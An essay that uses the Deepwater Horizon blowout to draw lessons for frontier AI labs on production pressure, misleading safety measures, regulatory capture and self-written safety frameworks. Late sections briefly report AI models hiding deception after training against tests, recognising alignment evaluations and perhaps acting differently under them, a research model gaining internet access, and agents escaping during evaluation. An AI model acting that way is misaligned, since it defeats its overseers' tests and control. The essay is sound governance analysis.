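# Deepwater Horizon as a Lesson for Frontier AI Labs

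## What happened at the Macondo well and how the comparison with AI is made

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing work on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, roughly 50 miles off Louisiana, when oil and gas broke into the well, rose to the rig and exploded. Engineers call this kind of uncontrolled flow a blowout. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days, causing the largest marine oil spill in history.

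Some writers on AI governance use the disaster as a warning about frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that experienced companies with a dangerous technology convinced themselves to take a bad risk, that a weak regulator failed to stop them, and that the same could happen with AI companies. Few in the field mention this accident, however. Comparisons with space shuttle, nuclear reactor or airliner accidents are more common.

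### The accident

Three companies did most of the work at Macondo. BP, the operator, leased the site, planned the well and had overall responsibility for decisions. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. The sea there was about 5,000 feet deep, and the well went down more than 13,000 feet further into the rock, according to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012).

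Oil and gas at that depth are under great pressure. Drillers hold them back by filling the well with a dense fluid, called mud, that presses down harder than the oil and gas press up. By mid-April BP had found its oil and wanted to plug the well so that other equipment could produce from it later. Plugging it meant removing much of the mud, and to do that safely the crew first needed another barrier, made of cement, at the bottom. Workers pump the cement down a steel pipe so that it flows out at the bottom and up into the gap between the steel and the rock, where it should harden and seal off the reservoir.

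The cement at Macondo did not seal the well. In the chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, President Obama's National Commission on the accident reported that Halliburton's mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and that Halliburton managers let the job go ahead apparently without first getting a good result. The crew finished pumping early on April 20 and thought the job had gone well, and BP sent home a team of contractors who had come to check the cement.

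The last check was a negative pressure test, in which the crew reduces the downward pressure by replacing some of the mud with lighter seawater, bleeds off whatever pressure is left, and watches. In a sealed well nothing happens, but if the pressure climbs again, something is pushing in from outside. At Macondo the pressure in the drill pipe climbed again, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The men on the rig discussed it and accepted a theory that heavy mud elsewhere in the well explained the reading. They then repeated the test on a separate, narrower line, saw no flow there, and passed the well.

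So they kept replacing mud with seawater, and as the weight in the well fell, oil and gas flowed in. The instruments showed signs of this for most of an hour, but the crew did not recognise what they meant. By the time mud spilled onto the rig, shortly after 9:40 in the evening, gas had already passed the valves on the seabed and was expanding as it rose through the last mile of pipe. The crew sent the flow through equipment on the rig that could not handle the volume, when they could have sent it overboard. Gas spread across the deck and ignited at about 9:49. Eleven people died, nine of whom worked for Transocean. Seventeen others were injured, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The rig burned for two days and sank.

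The last defence was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency. Some of its valves close around the drill pipe. Another, the blind shear ram, has blades that should cut through the pipe and close the hole completely. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the crew closed the valves around the pipe, which briefly stopped the flow. But closing them also left the pressure inside the pipe far higher than the pressure outside, and the pipe buckled and moved off centre. When the blades closed, they punctured the bent pipe and failed to seal the well. Investigators disagree about when the blades closed. The Board thinks it was on the night of the accident, days earlier than in other assessments, according to Offshore's *Buckled pipe at core of Macondo event says US Chemical Safety Board* (2014). The Board also found two cases of miswiring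 and two failed backup batteries in the controls for the blades, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill*.

Engineers stopped the flow in mid-July, and officials declared the well sealed on September 19. Government scientists estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil left the well, but in January 2015 Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans who tried the civil case, put the total at 4.0 million. He subtracted about 810,000 barrels that BP's ships had collected before it reached the sea, and concluded that 3.19 million barrels entered the Gulf.

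Accounts of the spill tend to give either the government's figure or the court's without saying which. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), an essay by the programmer and writer Greg Wilson, gives the government's total of "nearly five million barrels". *The BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Lewis, 2026), a case study from the University of Michigan, gives 134 million gallons, which is the court's 3.19 million barrels. About half of the gap depends on whether the oil that BP collected is counted. The rest comes from disagreement about how much oil flowed from the well. According to Lewis, the spill has cost BP more than $63.4 billion.

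### What the investigators concluded

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill traced the immediate causes of the Macondo blowout to "an overall failure of management" across BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Moritis's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* lists those causes from the Commission's January 2011 report: problems with the cementing, the pressure test, the plan for plugging the well and the use of the blowout preventer, as well as slowness to detect gas and failure to send the flow overboard. People on the rig often made critical decisions without knowing how much the well's safety depended on them, and several of those decisions saved the companies time and money.

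A committee of the National Academy of Engineering and the National Research Council traced the accident to the decision to go ahead with plugging the well even though repeated pressure tests had indicated that the cement was not holding. In its 2012 report, the committee also criticized the wider industry for being split among so many contractors that the parties tended not to take an overall view of safety. The Chemical Safety Board, whose technical work came later, concentrated on the blowout preventer and on how companies look after equipment that they need only in an emergency.

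The federal court, by contrast, had to divide up blame. In September 2014 Judge Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton.

These findings are mostly consistent, but they trace the accident back to different points, and BP's own inquiry went back the least far. In *Changing Business as Usual*, Richard Sears, the Commission's chief scientific and engineering adviser, complained that BP seemed to date the accident to a single minute that night, when in a sense it had started more than a year earlier, with the first design of the well. Anyone who draws a lesson from Macondo also has to choose how far back to look. An engineer can stop at the bent pipe, and a student of organisations can go back to the habits of three companies, but each will have found only some of what contributed to the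 accident.

### The form of the argument

Spelled out, each lesson for AI has three premises:

1. A certain condition helped to cause the Macondo accident.
2. Frontier AI labs share that condition.
3. The condition would have a like effect there.

If all three are true, that condition raises the labs' risk of a serious accident, and they have a reason to change it. Otherwise, they may have other reasons to change it, but Macondo does not provide one.

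In *Democratising AI*, a paper on what people mean by "democratising" AI, Seger and colleagues (2023) describe the spill as avoidable and attribute it largely to cost cutting by BP. They then point to fierce competition and large financial incentives among AI developers, and think it "reasonable to assume" that developers too are liable to make rash decisions about building and releasing models. This argument contains all three premises of the comparison. The first, about the cause of the spill, has good support from the Commission, although the Commission spread the blame over three companies. The other two are assumptions, and the paper presents them more or less as such. The argument also moves from cost cutting at BP to competition among labs, which is a different condition, since a company can cut costs without competitors and can race them while spending enormous sums.

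The first premise needs more support than the investigators' findings, because a condition can be present at an accident, and even contribute to it, without making such accidents likely. Lewis counts 90 large rigs and 3,500 production platforms in the Gulf between 2001 and 2010. Many of them had the same regulator and contractors as Macondo, and injuries and explosions were frequent, but none of the others had an accident on this scale. Conditions common to the whole industry therefore cannot alone explain why this well blew out.

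The second premise requires evidence from inside the labs, much of which is private. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The title uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs are drifting in this way, and cite the resignations of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of the labs' safety policies. They also admit that the same facts would fit organisations that are learning as they go. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves.

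Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Barkett and colleagues concede that an engineer can inspect a rubber seal and measure its wear, while the faults of an AI system are more diffuse and harder to tell from normal behaviour. They think this makes matters worse, because people cannot correct faults they cannot see. That may well be right, but the argument now rests on what is peculiar to AI and does not depend on the older accidents. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) defend the third premise more directly. They deny that AI is so novel that safety has to start from scratch, and hold that accidents arise from people, incentives and organisations interacting with machines of any kind. If so, organisational lessons ought to carry over better than technical ones.

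### Who makes the comparison

Few writers on AI mention Deepwater Horizon. Seger and colleagues cite it to argue that no single company should decide alone what risks to take with a powerful technology. Wilson fears that AI companies will gain the kind of hold over their regulators that the oil industry had over the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that regulated offshore drilling. Lewis discusses Macondo at much greater length, but applies the lessons to advanced nuclear reactors and does not discuss AI.

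In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer draws on the oil and gas industry in general. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence.) The engineer worries most about hidden failures, which go unnoticed in normal operation and show only when someone needs the failed part. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn a visible fault into a hidden one. The essay never mentions Macondo, though the failed batteries in the blowout preventer would have been a good example of a hidden failure.

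A larger body of work makes the same kind of argument from other accidents. Barkett and colleagues use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Kroll and colleagues add Chernobyl and several others, and conclude that good benchmark scores do not make a system safe. They regard talk of human extinction as a distraction, whereas the ExxonMobil engineer thinks extinction is extremely likely if AI work continues. The blog post *What will be AI's Challenger disaster?* (2025) starts from NASA's reforms after the shuttle was lost and raises the question of what it would take to change the safety culture of AI, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from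 the engineering discipline that studies accidents in software-controlled systems.

Writing on AI liability, insurance and safety cases usually takes nuclear power as its model. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that AI developers should bear strict but capped liability, as nuclear operators do. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he considers what "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's reputation. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues draw on the Fukushima accident in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), borrow the idea of a safety case from both aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bhardwaj's opinion piece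 *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model for AI companies. Such comparisons are common enough that a survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), gives domestic safety regulation its own category. For investigating incidents, Barkett and colleagues recommend the model of the independent US board that investigates air crashes.

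Macondo is in one way a better comparison for AI than the more popular examples, because it did much of its harm to outsiders, and that is the kind of harm that worries most of these writers. The deaths were on the rig, but most of the other damage fell on fishermen, coastal towns and wildlife that had no dealings with BP. The Challenger disaster killed the shuttle's own crew, and nearly everyone who died in the 737 MAX crashes was on board. Trout treats harm to outsiders separately from harm to a company's customers. Customers can take their business elsewhere and outsiders cannot, so the market gives the company less reason to avoid harming outsiders.

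## Commercial pressure and misleading measures of safety inside the company

BP had a strong commercial reason to finish the well quickly. Writers on safety use "production pressure" to mean pressure from cost, schedule or rivals to spend less time and money on safety. This pressure is easy to document at Macondo, but its effect on the people who made the decisions is harder to prove.

### Time and money at Macondo

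BP leased the Deepwater Horizon for about $533,000 a day, and running it cost more than $1 million a day, according to Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010). By the day of the blowout, BP had spent more than $142 million on a well it had expected to cost $96 million, according to the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The work was at least 38 days late by then. A House committee thought the rig's late departure for its next job might have cost BP as much as $21 million in lease fees, according to Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*.

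One time-saving decision concerned centralizers, which hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. If the pipe lies to one side, the cement can leave channels of mud through which oil and gas escape. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the Commission's main report, reports that BP's original designs called for 16 or more centralizers, while Bartlit's team, in the Commission's other volume, cites a January 2010 plan with at least 11. BP's supplier had six in stock. When a Halliburton engineer's computer model predicted that using only six would leave channels, BP flew 15 more to the rig.

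John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected to the new centralizers. They had separate collars that he thought could come loose or snag on the way down, and fitting them would take ten hours, which would cost about $220,000 in rig lease fees alone. BP used the six centralizers it already had. One of its engineers wrote to a colleague, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine".

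Guide's worry about snagging was a real engineering concern, and the Commission could not establish that the missing centralizers caused the blowout. But BP created the shortage by starting to order less than three weeks before it needed the parts, when the supplier asks for four to six weeks' notice. Nobody on the team compared the risk of a snag with the risk of bad cement.

BP also skipped a test of the finished cement. A crew from the oil-services company Schlumberger was waiting on the rig to run a cement evaluation log, which uses sound to find gaps in the cement behind the steel. BP's main criterion for running the log was whether fluid leaked into the rock during the cement job. None did, so BP sent the crew home. The lack of leakage was a good sign that the rock had held, but poor evidence that the cement was in the right place or had stayed stable. The Commission thought BP should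 have run the log, or found equivalent evidence, on a well with so many problems, though it granted that many companies wait until a later stage. It is doubtful that the log would have found the fault, because a valve assembly in the pipe would have kept the instruments away from the lowest part of the cement, as the National Academies pointed out.

Bartlit's team listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, including those on the centralizers and the log. In every case a less risky alternative was available, and seven of the nine choices saved time. (For the other two, the effect on time was unclear.)

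On November 8, 2010, two months before the Commission published its main report, Bartlit told a public hearing that his team had not yet seen a case in which "a human being made a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety", as UPI (2010) reported. Many people thought he was clearing BP. A Wall Street Journal blog wrote that he had "all but acquitted" the company, according to Facing South's *Oil spill commission's missing document adds insight to Gulf investigation* (2010).

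Bartlit's claim seems to have been narrower. In remarks to the Associated Press, quoted in the blog Musings of a Passing Stranger's *Money did not trump safety* (2010), he granted that "money enters in" when a rig costs $1.5 million a day. He denied only that people on the rig that night had knowingly traded safety for money. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, replied that disasters happen without anyone deciding to make that trade when a company's culture favours cutting corners, according to The Hill's *Markey hits spill commission finding on BP cost-cutting*.

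The final reports ended up close to Markey's position. The Commission wrote that many of the decisions clearly saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not", but it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. The National Academies found no explicit decision of that kind. Almost all of BP's staff denied feeling unusual pressure, but Bartlit's team still thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not.

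BP's records make that inference more persuasive. The company recorded the cost of about 10,000 items, down to a $15 cargo box, and compared the time for each task with the fastest on record. Its risk register for the well covered effects on time and cost but not safety. BP required outside reviewers to examine the plan before drilling began, but after that it left formal risk analysis mostly to the well team's discretion. Bartlit's team found that almost every decision that may have contributed to the blowout came during this later stage. An engineer who saved ten hours could show the saving the same day, while nobody calculated the added risk. Seger and colleagues attribute the spill to cost cutting, which suggests a more deliberate choice than these investigators found.

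### Personal safety and process safety

BP rewarded safety, but mainly personal safety, which means preventing individual injuries such as falls and is easy to count. Process safety means preventing rare large accidents such as explosions. The National Academies warn that success at personal safety does not reliably indicate success at process safety, because large accidents mostly have other causes.

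Blowouts are also too rare to track in the same way as worker injuries, which happen often enough for a company to compare one year with the next. A rig with a 1 percent chance of a blowout each year would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and its managers could easily take that clean record as proof of good practice.

In March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 others. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at all levels of the company. BP then appointed a review panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In 2007, three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the panel criticised BP for treating improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from large accidents.

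Guide's 2009 appraisal put safety first and measured it by recordable injuries. BP judged its rig supervisors similarly, by injuries and safety meetings. Appraisals helped determine bonuses, which could exceed $100,000 for senior staff. BP had no corresponding measure of whether someone's decisions had made a blowout more likely. Bartlit's team accepted that such a measure would be hard to devise, and thought this made formal reviews of risky decisions even more important.

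BP knew of the problem by 2008, when an internal review of its Gulf operations found that engineers and operating staff did not fully understand the major hazards and were missing signals that came before incidents. The company introduced stricter risk procedures in 2010, but too late to help at the Macondo well.

Executives from BP and Transocean were touring the rig on the day of the blowout. They walked into the drillers' cabin while the crew was struggling with the negative pressure test. At least one person on the tour could tell that there was a "little bit of a problem", but the tour moved on. Pat O'Bryan, a BP executive, also looked at the chart from an earlier test and said things looked good. The well had passed that test, but the test checked only whether the steel pipe could hold pressure in, not whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out.

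### Hidden failures

MIRI's essay, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, compares a hidden failure to a flat spare tyre, which a driver may not notice until it is needed. Failures in the blowout preventer could go unnoticed in the same way, because the crew needed its cutting blades only in an emergency. Two separate control units could trigger the blades automatically, so one could fail without disabling them. After the accident, investigators found low batteries in one unit and a faulty valve in the other. Such a backup protects a rig only if someone notices when the first unit fails, because otherwise the rig keeps operating with one unit while everyone believes it has two.

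According to the National Academies, companies rarely if ever tested a whole blowout preventer in the field. Such a test was expensive and awkward, it might wear out the equipment, and no regulation required it. Companies tested the parts and assumed that the whole would work. If the Chemical Safety Board is right that the blades closed on the night of the accident and hit a bent pipe, the faulty controls mattered less than the conditions in the well. The preventer had passed tests in a quiet well, but neither its design nor its testing allowed for the conditions during the blowout.

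### Pressure inside AI labs

Barkett and colleagues think AI labs face much the same production pressure. Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case. Three other conditions make this worse. Each release without a disaster makes the next look safer, warnings from safety staff do not reach the people who decide, and outside overseers depend on the companies for expertise.

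Some of the evidence from Macondo would support Barkett and colleagues. They reject the idea that disasters come from managers who coldly weigh lives against profits, and Bartlit's team found no such managers. Macondo also provides a good example of a warning that didn't reach the people who needed it. In December 2009, gas got into a well under another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after the barrier had passed the crew's test. Transocean concluded that "tested barriers can fail" and sent an advisory to its North Sea crews six days before the Macondo blowout, but Bartlit's team found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw it.

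The accident is a weaker example of slow drift because BP's team made most of its risky choices within a few weeks, on an unusually difficult well.

The evidence for AI labs is much thinner. Barkett and colleagues support their claim about production pressure largely with general and theoretical works, such as a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, and point to safety researchers who resigned and said that products had taken priority. They have nothing like BP's emails and staff appraisals, which became public only because the well blew out. They acknowledge that the full record of this sort of failure exists only after it happens.

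AI labs also face a different kind of commercial pressure than BP did. BP was paying by the day for a late well, and could have relieved the pressure by accepting a bigger loss. Bhardwaj describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because each may feel compelled to follow a rival that pushes ahead recklessly. If so, a lab cannot remove the pressure just by spending more, and the comparison with BP understates how hard it is to remove.

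Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. Some employ large safety teams and make safety part of their public image. BP's history suggests that this may not be enough, since BP had both the lesson of Texas City and its own 2008 review before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

To test whether labs are drifting or learning, Barkett and colleagues would collect successive versions of the labs' safety policies, along with the documents they publish about each model, and classify every change. They would check whether changes follow safety findings or rivals' moves, and also examine what changed. They expect learning to make the capability levels that trigger precautions more precise or stricter, and drift to make the wording more permissive. The researchers would then compare the pattern with public statements by people who left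 OpenAI, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike.

This test is sensible but may not give a clear answer, because a rival's new model is often also news about what AI can do, and the same event could be evidence for either side. Policies may also differ from practice. BP promised in its code of conduct to protect anyone who stopped work over a safety concern, but nobody stopped the work at Macondo.

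OpenAI has paused work at times, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always win. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At BP, by contrast, Guide complained to his superior three days before the blowout that last-minute changes had left the supervisors on the rig "flying by the seat of our pants". The superior told him to stay positive, and work continued.

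But BP had also cut work short for safety that month. After the rock cracked and mud leaked into it on April 9, the company stopped drilling 1,840 feet short of its planned depth and told its partners that "well integrity and safety" required it. BP gave up part of its plan when the danger was obvious, but then mishandled a series of smaller decisions that were not obviously dangerous. OpenAI's September pause also followed a visible failure, so it is good evidence that the company will accept a delay after such a failure, but weaker evidence of how its staff handle small decisions under a deadline. Those decisions can matter before a product reaches any customer. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped while they were still under evaluation.

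### Test results as a measure of safety

AI companies judge their models largely by benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and by evaluations for dangerous abilities or behaviour. But a convenient number can mislead, as an example from Kroll and colleagues shows.

Developers built a model to identify patients who needed extra medical care, using the cost of past treatment as a measure of how ill someone was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this problem. Like BP's injury rates, the spending figures were easy to obtain but measured something other than what they were used to represent. However, the model was far simpler than a frontier system, and the labs' evaluations often try to measure danger directly.

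The labs lack a figure for the risk of a rare, large accident. The MIRI engineer estimates that the highest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. As of December 2025, the engineer knew of no major AI lab that had published a concrete estimate of the risk left after its precautions. This gap is partly excusable, because refineries have decades of accident data from which to calculate such figures and AI companies do not. But it means that a lab can report excellent test results without anyone knowing what they imply about the risk of a catastrophe.

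The engineer worries more about training models to pass tests for deception, because a model that passes may only have learned to hide its deception. Halliburton did something comparable with its cement. After three laboratory tests indicated that the mixture was unstable, its staff doubled the time they spent conditioning the cement before testing it again, and got a result that arguably passed. The Commission saw no sign that they had based the longer time on any analysis of conditions in the well. Halliburton changed the test, whereas AI developers would be changing the model, but in both cases the pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first test would have been.

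A further problem with AI evaluations is that a model, unlike an oil well, may behave differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

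A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave as it would elsewhere, but evaluators can no longer take that for granted. They resemble the companies that tested blowout preventers in quiet wells more than BP's managers with their injury rates, because they are examining the right behaviour under conditions that may not match real use. The results could be wrong in either direction, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual or may do something harmful because it assumes that no real person will suffer.

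## Self-regulation and a weak regulator

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Department of the Interior agency responsible for checking BP's plans, had roughly 1,600 employees. After the spill, critics called it a clear case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

People use the term "regulatory capture" for at least four different failings. Officials may take gifts or bribes. An agency may go easy on an industry because it earns money from it. The agency may have too few experts to challenge what companies tell it, or it may let the industry's trade body write the rules. Critics accused the Minerals Management Service (MMS) of all four, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others, and some of the worst behaviour was in offices that had nothing to do with drilling safety.

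### What was wrong with the MMS

The most notorious scandal came from the royalty-in-kind office near Denver. The office took the government's share of production as oil and gas instead of cash and then sold it, and its employees did not inspect rigs. They took paid outside work and abused drugs and alcohol, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior IG's probe finds wide range of improper behavior in MMS RIK office* (2008).

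But some inspectors were also corrupt. *Island Operating Company, et al.* (2010), an investigation released by the Interior Department's acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, found that before 2007 inspectors at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had commonly accepted meals, hunting trips and entry to shooting contests from companies they regulated. One inspector wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In New Orleans, a regional supervisor named Don Howard accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from a drilling contractor. He then improperly issued a letter that seemed important to the contractor's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. The MMS fired him in January 2007, three years before the Macondo blowout, and Lake Charles staff told investigators that the gifts mostly stopped after his firing.

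Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, put more weight on the conflict between raising revenue and enforcing safety. He said the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "three distinct and conflicting missions", the third being to develop offshore energy. Yet the agency's revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and its safety regulators mainly near the Gulf, so different people collected the money and inspected the rigs.

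The lack of expertise is easier to connect with drilling. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission doubted that government could ever match the industry's technical knowledge, partly because government pays less. An agency that knows less than the companies it regulates has to trust much of what they tell it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency to Continue Negligent Offshore Drilling*, the MMS required blowout preventer tests half as often after the industry claimed that the equipment was more reliable than the agency had thought. More frequent tests might not have helped at Macondo, since companies tested preventers in quiet wells, but the MMS was poorly equipped to judge the industry's claim.

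The agency also relied on the industry for its rules, and had adopted at least 78 industry-produced standards. Many came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main standard-setter and main lobbyist. Two weeks after the blowout, the MMS finalised a rule on controlling undersea pressure, using wording that API had supplied. The rule had received two public comments, both favourable, one of them from BP. The Washington Post reported this in an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure* (2010).

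Industry officials told the Commission that API's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already meet. However, a comparison of the MMS with the US aviation and environmental regulators, in the magazine Resources, found that using industry standards did not in itself appear to compromise safety, provided that people with different interests help to write them and the agency gets an independent review before adopting them. The MMS had no regular procedure for outside review of its safety standards. Its inability to reliably tell good rules from weak ones may therefore have been a bigger problem than the fact that API wrote them.

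At Macondo, some of the most important rules did not exist. Federal regulations set no meaningful requirements for testing cement and none for the negative pressure test, which the crew misread on the night of the accident.

### From the MMS to AI regulation

In *Regulatory Capture*, published in May 2026, Greg Wilson uses the MMS to introduce the economist George Stigler's general argument, made in 1971, that regulators need not be corrupt to end up serving an industry. A new rule may cost a handful of companies hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them a strong reason to fight it, while each citizen loses too little from a weak rule to fight it. Regulators also hire from the industry because the experts work there, and those experts may hope to go back for higher pay. Over time, officials can come to share the companies' assumptions without anyone paying them to.

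Wilson thinks this is already happening with large technology platforms. He expects it to matter especially for AI, because the companies best able to advise governments about the risks also have the clearest interest in weak rules.

Wilson's account of the MMS is less reliable than his argument. He writes that companies' safety records "had been falsified" and that inspection reports had been rubber-stamped. A confidential source alleged that some inspectors let company staff fill in inspection forms in pencil, then wrote over the pencil in ink. Kendall's investigators found both pencil and ink in a small number of the 556 files they reviewed, but could not tell whether anyone had altered them fraudulently. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case over Lake Charles. Wilson is right about the meals and gifts, but he does not mention that much of the worst conduct was in the office that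 sold oil.

The evidence for his point about careers is better. One inspector checked four of a company's platforms while he was negotiating a job with it, and reported no violations. He had found 16 violations in 47 earlier inspections of its platforms, or about one for every three inspections, so four clean inspections could easily be chance, but he still had a conflict of interest. Danielle Brian testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that two former MMS directors went on to lead an offshore trade association.

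These corrections don't undermine Stigler's argument, because it doesn't depend on bribery. API's role in writing the rules supports the argument better than the scandals do, but Wilson leaves it out.

### Was the MMS captured?

Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public policy, argues in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014) that commentators settled on regulatory capture as an explanation too quickly. He says they mostly asked why the MMS was captured, and gave much less thought to the extent of the capture or how much it explained the spill.

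His own explanation begins with the agency's origins. The Interior Department created the MMS in 1982 because the US Geological Survey had neglected revenue collection in favour of science. It put revenue and offshore regulation in units so separate that they had trouble sharing data on how much oil companies produced. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan concluded that if either job interfered with the other, it was regulation that impeded revenue collection. He puts more weight on Congress, presidents and the public, who all pressed the agency to promote energy production. For years, Congress treated the MMS mainly as a revenue collector and showed little interest in its safety regulation. The agency's budgets also favoured revenue.

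The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* argues that when the MMS rushed the permits for BP's well, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. The post relies partly on an interview with Chris Oynes, who had run the agency's Gulf office and had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But the pressure to move quickly was public. In 2001, President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to speed up projects that would increase energy production.

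In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), Carrigan compares a broad set of federal agencies and finds that regulators with other duties perform worse on average. He argues that splitting up those duties can be even worse if they depend on each other.

He is persuasive about the revenue conflict but less so when he plays down the industry's influence. He argues that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining safety, but Congress wanted more drilling and was not watching closely. The gifts also reached the regulatory side, in Lake Charles and New Orleans. And the political pressure for drilling came partly from the companies, since API lobbied for it.

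One episode fits neither account neatly. For years the MMS tried to require every offshore company to have a complete safety management system, but API led the opposition, and the rule became final only after the blowout. If the agency had simply sided with the industry, it would not have kept proposing a rule the industry disliked, but with firm political support it would presumably have finalized the rule sooner.

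If Carrigan is right, the lesson for AI is harder to act on. Wilson thinks three things protect a regulator: public attention, staff whose careers do not depend mainly on the industry, and enough money for technical independence. An AI regulator could have all three and still go easy on the labs because elected politicians want economic growth or fear falling behind China. Public attention would help only if the public wanted caution. Legislators would have to decide how much delay they will accept for safety, write that into the agency's duties, and keep asking about it in years when nothing goes wrong. The National Commission seems to have had both dangers in mind, since it wanted the offshore regulator to have political autonomy as well as technical expertise.

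For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Interviews can identify channels of influence but cannot measure how much any of them changes a law.

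Some US states have since passed laws on frontier AI, so the fear that there would be no regulation at all was too pessimistic, at least in those states. But a central requirement of those laws is that companies publish safety rules they have written themselves.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

These documents are known as frontier safety frameworks. Typically, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. The company usually also decides whether a model has reached the danger level, and it can change the rules later.

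An AI lab that writes its own rules has more freedom than an oil company had under API's standards. Many companies had to agree on an API standard, and once the MMS had adopted it, BP could not relax it alone. A lab can set its rules without waiting for its slowest competitor, so it can promise more than the industry as a whole would accept. But that promise is hard to keep when competitors have not made it.

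Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the original form of that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk. The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead.

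OpenAI, by contrast, added safeguards in 2026. In a November account of how it manages frontier risk, which also described its September pause, the company said it would use safety cases and require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. This change would probably count as learning under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose for telling learning from drift, because it followed a safety failure. Anthropic's change is harder to classify. Its reasoning refers openly to competitors, which suggests drift, but its admission that it cannot keep a promise alone may also reflect learning. Neither company needed an outside body's approval for its change.

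### An industry safety institute

After Macondo, the National Commission wanted stricter self-regulation alongside government oversight. Its model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies founded in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident.

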